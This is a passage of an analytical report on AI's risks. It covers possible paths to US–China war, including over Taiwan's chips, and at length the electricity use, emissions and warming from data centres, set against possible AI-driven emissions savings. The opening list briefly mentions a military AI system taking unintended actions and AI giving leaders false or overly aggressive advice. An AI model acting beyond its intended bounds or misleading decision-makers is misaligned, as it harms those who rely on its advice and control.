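- AI causes economic and social turmoil, and leaders look for an enemy abroad
- a military AI system takes an action that nobody intended
- AI gives leaders false or overly aggressive advice

The researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders have usually tried to calm crises, nuclear weapons make aggression dangerous, and human oversight and international institutions also provide protection. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 fits this view because officials caught the mistake before anyone was hurt.

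Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt the first and third paths, because cheap drones or a strong economy would not protect an aggressor's cities. It is a weaker reason to doubt the second. If leaders believe that a rival's AI will soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they have a reason to attack before they lose their deterrent. The six paths can also combine. For example, turmoil at home could bring a more aggressive leader to power, who might be more likely to believe a false report.

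### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Factories in Taiwan, nearly all owned by TSMC, make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States has restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022, so Taiwan is helping China's main rival stay ahead in AI.

This gives China a possible reason to attack or blockade Taiwan. Stopping chip production would be enough to hurt American developers. China would not need to capture the factories, which depend on foreign machines, materials and software and would probably stop working in a war. If a developer's computing power would otherwise double every year, a two-year halt in new chips would leave it with a quarter of what it had planned. But the chips it already owned would keep working, so the United States would keep its lead for some time.

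Chips are also a reason for restraint. Chinese industry depends on Taiwanese chips too, and losing them would damage the economies of China, the United States and most of their trading partners. Both countries are trying to reduce this dependence. China is building its own chip industry, and TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The more they succeed, the less each would lose from a war. China would also gain less from stopping production in Taiwan, since the United States could get more of its chips elsewhere.

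The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race. China has claimed the island since 1949, and the two governments would still disagree about it if Taiwan made no chips. AI adds to an existing danger of war, and it may affect when a war starts if one side thinks it is about to fall permanently behind. A war that began for other reasons could also spread to AI facilities. Delaney observes that Chinese attacks on US data centres would seem less extraordinary if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

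### Shorter forecasts and what governments have discussed

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they once did. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and say that many now expect human-level AI within a decade. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted in 2025 that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work.

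The sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time the United States and China have to build trust, agree on red lines and develop ways to inspect data centres. Today's leaders may also have to make decisions they had expected to leave to their successors. An earlier arrival does not by itself make either country more likely to dominate, because American and Chinese systems could improve together.

Experts disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but a government that believes AI will decide its survival has strong reasons for secrecy.

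Donald Trump has encouraged that belief, saying in a statement reported in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that American policy could provoke it to start. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Their scepticism makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also means China may not be making the threats that MAIM depends on.

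Governments have barely addressed this problem in their talks. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the inconclusive 2026 talks in Geneva were about military AI. Neither covered a company trying to build superintelligence in a civilian data centre. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that a traditional treaty could cover such a project, because inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI. This could help governments judge a rival's armed forces, but it would do less to reduce the risk from a civilian system that could quickly design new weapons.

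Other proposals are meant to make coming second less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. A government can begin this work without an agreement. In the invented example, if such preparations raised the value of coming second from 5 points to 30, waiting would be worth 38 points instead of 23, and the government would no longer have a reason to attack.

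## How much data centres add to emissions and warming

The race to build advanced AI also adds to climate change. This effect is easier to estimate than the chance of a war. Multiplying the electricity data centres use by the carbon intensity of that electricity gives tonnes of carbon dioxide, which can then be converted into degrees of warming. Most of the figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts.

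### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), an IEA report from April. Use at sites built mainly for AI rose by 50 per cent. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that world electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent.

Spencer and Singh expect data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand. Another IEA forecast, reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, puts world demand that year at 33,600 TWh, which would make the share 2.8 per cent. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and data centres used 1.7 per cent of that. Data centres would account for slightly under a tenth of the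 growth in demand over those five years, which matches the estimate in Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*.

The IEA's main annual forecast, the November 2026 World Energy Outlook, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, slightly more than it projected in April (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The figure is rounded, so the real revision may be less than 50 TWh. Davies (2026), in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, attributes it to the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

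In both forecasts, data centres' electricity use doubles in five years, growing by about 14 per cent a year, which is slower than in 2025. The expected slowdown is much sharper at AI-focused sites, where Spencer and Singh forecast that use will triple by 2030. That is growth of 25 per cent a year, half the latest rate. If use at these sites kept growing by 50 per cent a year, it would reach 7.6 times its 2025 level by 2030.

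Some of this electricity is not used for AI, because data centres also store files and stream video. About three-quarters of the growth in data centres will serve AI, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the World Energy Outlook. If AI also accounts for three-quarters of the growth in their electricity use, and AI-focused sites triple their use by 2030, those sites used about 175 TWh in 2025 and will use about 525 TWh in 2030. Attributing all data-centre emissions to AI would therefore overstate its share by a factor of nearly two in 2030, and by more today.

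### How forecasters get these numbers

Forecasters start with shipments of servers, which tell them how many machines are in use. They multiply this by the power each machine draws at full load, by its average utilisation, and by an overhead for cooling and other losses. Take a million AI chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of the server. If they run at 70 per cent of full power on average and cooling adds 20 per cent, their yearly use is:

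1,000,000 × 1.4 kW × 0.7 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.3 TWh

At 50 per cent of full power, the same chips would use 7.4 TWh. Companies rarely publish how heavily they use their chips, so even estimates of current electricity use are uncertain. Spencer and Singh ask for more systematic disclosure.

Efficiency is harder to forecast. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Spencer and Singh calculate that if simple AI text replies replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text reply. The projected growth depends on such uses, according to Kauf's IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). If the energy per task falls to a tenth while people ask for 12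 times as much work, electricity use rises by 20 per cent. Part of the extra demand is a rebound effect, but part would have happened anyway as models learned to do more.

Forecasters must then estimate how many of the servers can be connected to power. Kauf lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging. Spencer and Singh expect the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Funding could also run short. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and plan to invest 75 per cent more in 2026. They can no longer pay for all of it themselves, so construction would slow if investors lost confidence in AI.

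Adding up announced projects would greatly overestimate future electricity use. In Britain, developers have proposed 140 data centres that could need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If they drew that much power all year, they would use 438 TWh, or 90 per cent of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Most will presumably never open. The IEA now uses satellites to track construction at 93 large AI sites, and 金融界 reports a tenfold rise in capacity within two years.

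The agency published a range of scenarios in April 2025. In the central one, data centres use up to 1,200 TWh in 2035, according to Khattak's *AI’s Energy Hunger Redraws Map of Global Power Demand*. They use about 700 TWh if AI adoption is slow and bottlenecks persist, and about 970 TWh if efficiency improves faster. The highest scenario is about 1,700 TWh. That is 45 per cent above the central one and around 4.4 per cent of world electricity demand, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. A year later, Spencer and Singh thought bottlenecks had made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but saw more room for it afterwards.

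### How earlier forecasts have fared

The April 2025 forecast was for data centres' electricity use to rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, and the growth of 17 per cent in 2025 was in line with it. But one year is a short test, and older forecasts have been both too high and too low.

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres and cryptocurrencies would together use just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2026, including about 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies. That leaves about 640 TWh for data centres. If their electricity use grows by 17 per cent again in 2026, it will reach only about 570 TWh.

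By contrast, forecasters at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory underestimated the growth in electricity use. In 2016 they expected American data centres to use 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. They had good reason to expect little growth. Eric Masanet and colleagues later found that the computing done in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018 while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent, largely because companies moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms to large, efficient sites. But companies could make that move only once, and as AI servers spread, American data centres' electricity use reached 176 TWh in 2023.

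An error of this size matters a great deal to a company planning a power line but much less for the climate, because twice a very small amount of warming is still very small.

### Coal, gas and cleaner power

Coal supplied about 30 per cent of data centres' electricity in 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), an AFP report. The mix differs widely between countries. According to the World Energy Outlook, as reported by TechCentral.ie, gas is expected to supply around 60 per cent in the United States in 2030, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70 per cent in the European Union.

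A coal plant typically emits about 0.95 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and an efficient gas plant about 0.4 kg. At those rates, coal would add about 0.45 kg to the average kilowatt-hour used by data centres in China, and gas would add about 0.24 kg in the United States. In the European Union, gas would add 0.12 kg if it supplied all the electricity that renewables did not, but the actual figure is lower because nuclear plants supply some of that electricity. Training the same model could easily release twice as much carbon dioxide in one country as in another.

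American developers are also building their own gas plants, because a grid connection can take years. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of planned and proposed projects, but developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas worldwide by 2030. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so a developer that generates its own power needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site's demand, and usually batteries as well.

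If developers build 20 gigawatts of on-site gas plants, 50% more than their sites need, the plants would supply about 117 TWh a year. Small turbines and engines waste more fuel than large plants. At 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 58 million tonnes a year, compared with 35 million tonnes for the same electricity from a grid at 0.3 kg. The extra 23 million tonnes would raise the average carbon intensity of all data centres by less than 0.03 kg per kilowatt-hour. On-site gas is a bigger concern in the long term, because a turbine installed in 2028 could still be running in the 2050s.

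The Iran war has made the future electricity mix harder to predict. By mid-2026, disrupted shipments had pushed gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest since the crisis of 2022–23, according to the IEA. Expensive gas could lead developers there to choose renewables, but it could also keep coal use high.

Average carbon intensity can also understate a data centre's emissions, because nuclear plants and wind farms don't produce more when one opens. The extra electricity comes from plants with spare capacity, which usually burn coal or gas. The IEA expects renewable output to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030 (*Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*), and Down To Earth reports that demand will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year. Data centres account for about 93 TWh of that yearly growth in demand. Without them, new renewables would cover nearly all the remaining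 growth, and new nuclear plants could start replacing coal and gas.

Energymagz reports that the IEA expects emissions from power stations to stay broadly flat until 2030. Without the growth in data centres, those emissions would probably fall slightly. So data centres can keep fossil fuel plants running even if all the centres buy wind power, unless their purchases fund wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built.

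### From tonnes to degrees

For a first estimate, take a carbon intensity of 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour:

950 billion kWh × 0.4 kg = 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

This is about 1 per cent of the world's energy emissions, which are roughly 38 billion tonnes a year. To turn tonnes into degrees, climate scientists use the fact that warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, because much of it stays in the air for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Ten years at 380 million tonnes makes 3.8 billion tonnes:

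3.8 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.0017°C

The IEA's figures imply a lower carbon intensity. In its April 2026 report, the IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. Data centres use 485 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so that is 0.36 kg per kilowatt-hour. The World Energy Outlook projects that emissions will rise by 70 per cent by 2030 while electricity use doubles, which gives about 300 million tonnes, or 0.30 kg per kilowatt-hour.

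The starting point is uncertain, however. In 2025 the agency put emissions at 180 million tonnes, as The Star reported, when data centres were using only 415 TWh, which works out to 0.43 kg per kilowatt-hour. If that rate still held a year later, emissions in 2030 will be closer to 360 million tonnes.

The table compares these estimates with two worse cases. One is the IEA's highest scenario for 2035, in which emissions rise by as much as 180 per cent, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. In the other, coal supplies all the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which nobody expects.

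| Case | Electricity (TWh a year) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) | Warming from ten such years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 950 | 0.40 | 380 | 0.0017°C |
| World Energy Outlook for 2030, lower starting point | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 | 0.0014°C |
| World Energy Outlook for 2030, higher starting point | 1,000 | 0.36 | 360 | 0.0016°C |
| Highest scenario for 2035 | 1,700 | 0.30 | 500 | 0.0023°C |
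| All growth since 2025 from coal | 950 | 0.65 | 620 | 0.0028°C |

Evans reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. People emitted 41.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and ten years at that rate would add about 0.19°C. Given the range in the climate panel's estimate, the figure could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.26°C. The width of that range is about 100 times the warming that data centres would add in the same ten years.

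The added risk of a climate catastrophe is correspondingly small. Suppose, using a made-up figure for illustration, that each extra 0.1°C raised the chance of crossing a dangerous tipping point by one percentage point. Ten years of data centres emitting 300 million tonnes a year would then raise the chance by about 0.014 points, or 1 in 7,000. Some people would consider even that too much for a disaster of this size, but the same objection applies much more strongly to cars, steel and cement, which emit far more.

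### What the calculation leaves out

Electricity is only part of AI's footprint. e-mc2.gr calls the full footprint "likely to be far higher", but chip making alone doesn't seem large enough to support that claim. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used roughly 25 TWh a year in the mid-2020s. At about 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that produces some 12 million tonnes a year, equal to 7 per cent of data centres' emissions. This figure includes the chips TSMC makes for phones and laptops. Memory factories, steel and concrete add more emissions, as does methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from gas wells and pipelines. These sources could raise the total substantially, but the total would have to increase more than fiftyfold for ten years of emissions to add 0.1°C of warming.

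Data centres also have local effects that a worldwide average doesn't show. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf, so they often compete with homes and factories for the same power lines. More than 2,500 gigawatts of renewable, storage and large-load projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, Energymagz reports. If a data centre delays a solar farm's connection, the lost clean power causes extra emissions that nobody attributes to the data centre. Higher electricity prices could have a similar effect by putting people off electric cars and heat pumps. But the IEA says data centres need not raise prices, and that in places with spare capacity they can lower them by spreading the cost of the grid over more customers.

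The calculation also leaves out emissions that AI helps other industries avoid and any effect AI companies have on climate policy, such as delays in closing coal plants.

The largest omission may be economic growth. If AI makes workers more productive, people will earn more and buy more goods, which take energy to make. The IEA estimates that this could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, that would add 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, which could be several times data centres' own emissions. Ten years of extra emissions at the high end would add only about 0.007°C of warming. The IEA thinks energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

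Its estimate assumes a fairly ordinary boost to the economy. Some AI researchers expect much faster growth once AI can do most work, including designing and building more data centres. If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years after 2030, it would reach about 15,000 TWh in 2050, more than half of what the whole world used in 2025. At 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour, emissions from 2030 to 2050 would add about 0.014°C of warming. In 2050, data centres would be emitting 4.6 billion tonnes a year, a ninth of today's world total, and adding 0.002°C every year instead of every decade. Such growth would require a great many new power stations, and the warming would depend mostly on how many of them burned coal or gas.

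## AI as a tool for cutting emissions, and its effect on climate policy

AI could cut emissions outside data centres by helping the rest of the economy use much less fuel, and these cuts might be several times larger than the data centres' own emissions. It could also raise emissions by helping companies extract oil or by giving governments a reason to weaken climate policy. These effects are harder to measure than data centres' electricity use, and most of the figures are estimates of what could happen by 2035.

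### Where the savings could come from

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. If they expect 10 gigawatts of wind power but know the forecast could be 2 gigawatts too high, they keep 2 gigawatts of other plants ready, often gas plants that burn fuel while they wait. If the forecast error shrank by 15 per cent, they could keep only 1.7 gigawatts ready. Spencer and Singh report that an AI model in Chile, up to 15 per cent more accurate than the previous industry standard, has helped operators use more wind power and switch off turbines less often.

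AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. A line can safely carry more current when wind cools it, but many operators use a fixed limit meant for hot, still days. Software that estimates a line's actual temperature lets them raise the limit. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that this and other uses of AI could free as much as 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity.

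In buildings, software can learn when people need heating or cooling and save around 10 per cent of the energy, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. Factories can make many small savings. A Brazilian AI tool predicts conditions inside a blast furnace so that operators use less fuel for each tonne of iron, and a better mix of fuels can save just over 2 per cent of the energy used to make cement.

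Most of these tools are small, specialised models. Spencer and Singh say such models typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large models behind chatbots. The world could therefore get much of the emissions savings without most of the new data centres, although techniques from the large models have improved the small ones.

AI can also search for better materials. At one American laboratory, it predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual physics calculations, and one candidate could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent. However, the IEA calculates that energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took over 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and 20 more to reach a mass market. Even if AI halved both periods, a material discovered in 2026 would not reach the mass market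 until around 2051.

### What the estimates for 2035 assume

In its Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA estimates that AI tools that already work would cut carbon dioxide emissions from industry, transport and buildings by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if they spread across whole industries. This is about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions that year, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs AI may bring. It assumes that companies overcome many of today's barriers but that some remain, such as poor digital infrastructure in some regions.

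Stern, Romani and colleagues, at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, give a higher figure in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimate that AI could cut emissions of all greenhouse gases by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars alone. Earlier estimates came from companies that sell AI, including Microsoft and Google.

The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. Electricity accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving, on the assumption that AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20 per cent. Most of that gain would have to come from wasting less power and running the equipment better, because AI can't increase the wind or sunlight. In most large markets, operators discard less than a tenth of the wind and solar power available. If AI raised output by 5 per cent, the saving from electricity would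 be about 0.45 billion tonnes.

Meat and dairy account for 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes of the emissions cuts. Without AI, substitutes would take 8 to 14 per cent of the market by 2035. In the most ambitious case, AI finds proteins that taste better and cost no more than meat and dairy, and substitutes take 27 to 50 per cent, which would be a remarkable change in nine years. Cars account for the remaining 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly through shared journeys.

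The table compares the potential savings with the emissions of all data centres in 2035, including emissions from non-AI work. The last column gives the share of the potential savings needed to cancel those emissions.

| Estimate for 2035 | Potential saving (billion tonnes) | Data-centre emissions (billion tonnes) | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, central scenario | 1.4 | 0.35 | 25% |
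| IEA, highest scenario | 1.4 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Stern and colleagues, most favourable | 5.4 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Stern and colleagues, least favourable | 3.2 | 1.6 | 50% |

The IEA's figure excludes power stations and food, so the two sets of savings overlap only for cars. Leaving out food, Stern and colleagues' estimates imply that AI would save about 2.3 billion tonnes, nearly seven times the IEA's figure of 0.35 billion tonnes for data centre emissions. With the smaller gain in wind and solar output, AI would save about 1 billion tonnes, or about three times what data centres emit.

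AI could plausibly cut emissions by more than data centres produce, but even the full saving the IEA estimates would avoid only about 0.006°C of warming per decade. That would be a useful addition to climate policy but much too small to replace it.

### Why the savings have barely started

None of these figures is an observed saving. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure the tools spread widely, so their effect could still be marginal in 2035.

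Google has published one of the larger estimates of emissions savings already made. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, estimates that nine of the company's products, including thermostats, fuel-saving routes in Google Maps and driverless taxis, cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. This is about 3 per cent of the potential reduction the IEA estimates for 2035. The figure relies on Google's own estimate of what customers would have emitted without the products, which nobody can observe directly.

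In a 2025 survey of energy companies, the IEA found that the biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills among their staff. From 2018 to 2024, the share of AI specialists in utilities, oil, gas and mining was on average 40 per cent lower than in industries such as finance and education. Energy companies also keep their data in old systems that don't work together, and fear that sharing it would help hackers. Only 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters are smart, and only a tenth of electricity use is in places with open-data policies.

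Regulation can discourage utilities from using the software even when it works. Spencer and Singh point out that many utilities earn an approved return on their investment in equipment. If a regulator allows a return of 8 per cent, a utility that builds a $100 million power line earns $8 million a year. If it avoids the line by buying $5 million of software, it earns $400,000 at most. Customers would be better off with the software, but the utility has a reason to build the line. More capable AI may ease the shortage of skills, but it won't change this incentive.

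Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow progress with the construction of data centres. This matters for the comparison in the table because any use of a data centre causes emissions, while the savings require thousands of utilities, factories and landlords to change how they work.

### Rebound and more oil

Slow adoption and the rebound effect both reduce the saving, roughly as follows:

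actual saving = potential saving × share of the tools adopted × (1 − rebound)

If companies adopted 40 per cent of the tools in the IEA's case and the rebound effect cancelled 30 per cent of the saving, AI would cut emissions by 0.39 billion tonnes (1.4 × 0.4 × 0.7), barely more than data centres would emit. If companies adopted only 20 per cent, with the same rebound effect, AI would save about 0.2 billion tonnes, less than data centres would emit.

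Neither the IEA nor Stern and colleagues subtract any rebound, though the IEA warns that driverless cars could draw people away from public transport. If AI cut the energy used per kilometre by 10 per cent, an 11 per cent increase in driving would cancel the saving. The increase could be much larger. In a 2018 experiment, Mustafa Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate owning a driverless car, and their cars travelled 83 per cent further. The group was tiny and the novelty might have worn off, but participants sent their cars on errands without them, which driverless cars would also make easy.

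The IEA estimates that AI tools could save about 3 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. But economic growth driven by AI could cancel much or all of that saving by raising energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent, especially if energy companies remain slow to adopt the tools.

Oil and gas companies have been quicker to adopt AI, which they use to interpret underground surveys, simulate reservoirs and predict when equipment will fail. According to the IEA, they had 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024. Computing power is a poor measure of how much more oil they produce. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's technology could help raise output in the Permian Basin, an American oil field, by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. At 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, burning that much oil would release about 8 million tonnes a year. The net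 increase in emissions would be smaller, because some of the oil would replace oil from elsewhere.

Burning oil and gas releases roughly 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. AI would have to raise the amount the world burns by about 7 per cent to cancel the IEA's whole potential saving, which seems unlikely while demand is growing slowly. But if companies and households achieved only a fifth of that saving, an increase of 1.4 per cent would cancel it. AI can also reduce the oil and gas industry's own emissions by finding methane leaks in satellite data, which saves gas that companies could sell.

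### Technology companies' climate pledges

Before the AI boom, the largest technology companies promised deep cuts in their emissions. In 2026, all four companies in the table reported large increases. The figures come from ESG Dive for Google, *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* (The Next Web, 2026), *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (Transport Topics, 2026), and *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026).

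| Company | Rise in the latest year | Rise since the baseline | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18% | 81% since 2019 | Net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft | 25% | 58% since 2020 | Carbon negative by 2030 |
| Amazon | 16% | 58% since 2019 | Net zero by 2040 |
| Meta | 45% | – | Net zero by 2030, under review |

AI is not the only cause. Amazon's 81 million tonnes, by far the largest total available, include emissions from its delivery business. Companies also have some choice in how they count emissions. Google's electricity use rose by 37 per cent in 2025, yet Brandt reports that emissions from its own operations fell by 2 per cent. Google's method lets it subtract emissions when it buys renewable power, even if a data centre runs partly on gas at night and somebody else uses the matching solar power at noon. Google's total emissions still rose because those from its supply chain, which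 includes factories making chips and servers, grew by 25 per cent.

Microsoft's increase looks worse partly because its accounting became stricter. The company paused purchases of certificates from existing wind and solar farms. These certificates had lowered its reported emissions without adding new power to the grid. Smith and Nakagawa (2026), in *Responsibly building the AI future*, report that electricity and other purchased energy rose from nearly 2 per cent of the company's emissions to 13 per cent. Total emissions rose from 16.2 to 20.3 million tonnes, so purchased energy accounts for about 2.3 million of the 4.1 million extra tonnes. Without those 2.3 million tonnes, emissions would have risen by about 11 per cent.

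Meta is reconsidering the timing of its 2030 net zero goal, according to BusinessGreen's *Meta to re-evaluate 'timelines' for 2030 net zero goal* (2026). Google says its climate goals are "getting harder" to reach, and Microsoft denies lowering its ambition. The missed targets matter less because of the companies' own emissions than because the companies might stop buying renewable power. Technology companies signed around 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. If they gave up their pledges, wind and solar developers could lose some of their best customers.

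### Coal, gas and the argument for putting AI first

Rising electricity demand gives utilities and governments a reason to keep old power stations open. In May 2025, days before the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Energy Department ordered it to keep running, citing a risk of power shortages. The month before, the president had named AI data centres as a cause of growing demand in an executive order.

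A one-gigawatt coal plant that runs 60 per cent of the time emits about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Keeping it open for five more years would add as much as 25 million tonnes, or about 14 million if gas would have replaced it. Some of these emissions are already counted in the data centres' total, so adding the two figures would count them twice. It is also easy to blame AI for changes that have other causes. American coal use rose in 2025, but the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* attributes this to high gas prices, which made coal the cheaper fuel.

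New gas plants can emit carbon dioxide for decades. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. If the 20 gigawatts of on-site plants in the earlier example ran for 30 years, they would release 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Owners could run the plants less as cleaner power gets cheaper, but they would have a reason to lobby against rules that forced the plants to close early.

Some people argue that AI should take priority over climate goals because it matters too much for national security to wait for cleaner electricity. Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals in any case and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dismissed "radical climate dogma" and called for keeping important power stations open.

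Schmidt's bet is reasonable if it concerns only data centres, because their warming effect is very small and a modest improvement in the chance of finding much cheaper clean energy could outweigh it. But companies rarely have to choose between AI and clean power. If clean electricity cost data centres an extra $30 per megawatt-hour, supplying all the electricity they used in 2025 would cost about $15 billion more a year. That is some 2 per cent of the roughly $700 billion that five technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The companies could afford this, but they are short of time, and a gas plant can sometimes start sooner than a wind farm can get a grid connection.

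The argument becomes more dangerous when governments apply it to the whole economy. If looser climate policy raised the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 1 per cent, it would add about 0.4 billion tonnes a year, more than the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035. Nobody has measured how much AI contributes to decisions to loosen climate policy. Much of the loosening might have happened without AI, because the Trump administration opposed climate policy for other reasons.

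If electricity bills rise, voters may demand limits on data centres, or they may blame climate rules and vote to repeal them. Regulators are trying to keep the cost away from households. From January 2027, Virginia will charge very large users under a separate rate, with minimum payments and exit fees. In Canada, Hydro-Québec has proposed roughly doubling the price for large data centres. Several technology companies have made a non-binding pledge to the US government to limit their effect on other customers' bills. Data centres' water use has also drawn opposition, including a protest by residents of Johor, Malaysia, in February 2026.

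### Clean power that data centres help to pay for

The same demand can speed up the shift to clean energy. A developer borrows more cheaply to build a wind farm if a rich company has agreed to buy its power for 15 years. Google signed contracts for over 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025. Microsoft has contracted 40 gigawatts of renewables since 2020, 19 of which are running, according to Microsoft's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*.

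Some of these projects would have found other buyers. Wind and solar are already cheap, and the world added nearly 600 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2024, so even Microsoft's contracts are too small to lower the price of solar panels much. Technology companies could make a larger difference to technologies that hardly anyone has built. Spencer and Singh report that the companies' planned purchases from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts during 2025, and that they are also backing new kinds of geothermal power and very large batteries. Buying the first reactors, which ordinary utilities would not risk, might make later ones cheaper. But the first of these reactors are not due until around 2030, while the gas plants are under construction now.

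### The energy shock of 2026

The war with Iran has affected emissions more quickly than AI has. Since March 2026 it has repeatedly blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passes. Some countries switched from gas to coal, and the IEA expects coal-fired generation to rise by 1.4 per cent in 2026, according to The Jordan Times' *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war* (2026). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts a 1 per cent rise in power-sector emissions, partly because of the weather. That is an increase of roughly 140 million tonnes, not far below the yearly emissions of all the world's data centres combined.

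The longer-term effect may be the opposite. Evans reports that many governments now see electric cars and domestic energy as protection against the next shock, and that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The IEA changed its main scenarios little but added a case in which a stronger response to the crisis makes oil and gas use fall faster. High fuel prices also make fuel-saving AI tools more profitable. However, domestic energy can include coal as well as wind, and governments at the November climate talks in Turkey did not adopt a goal of supplying 35 per cent of energy as electricity by 2035.

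### Forecasts and disaster warnings

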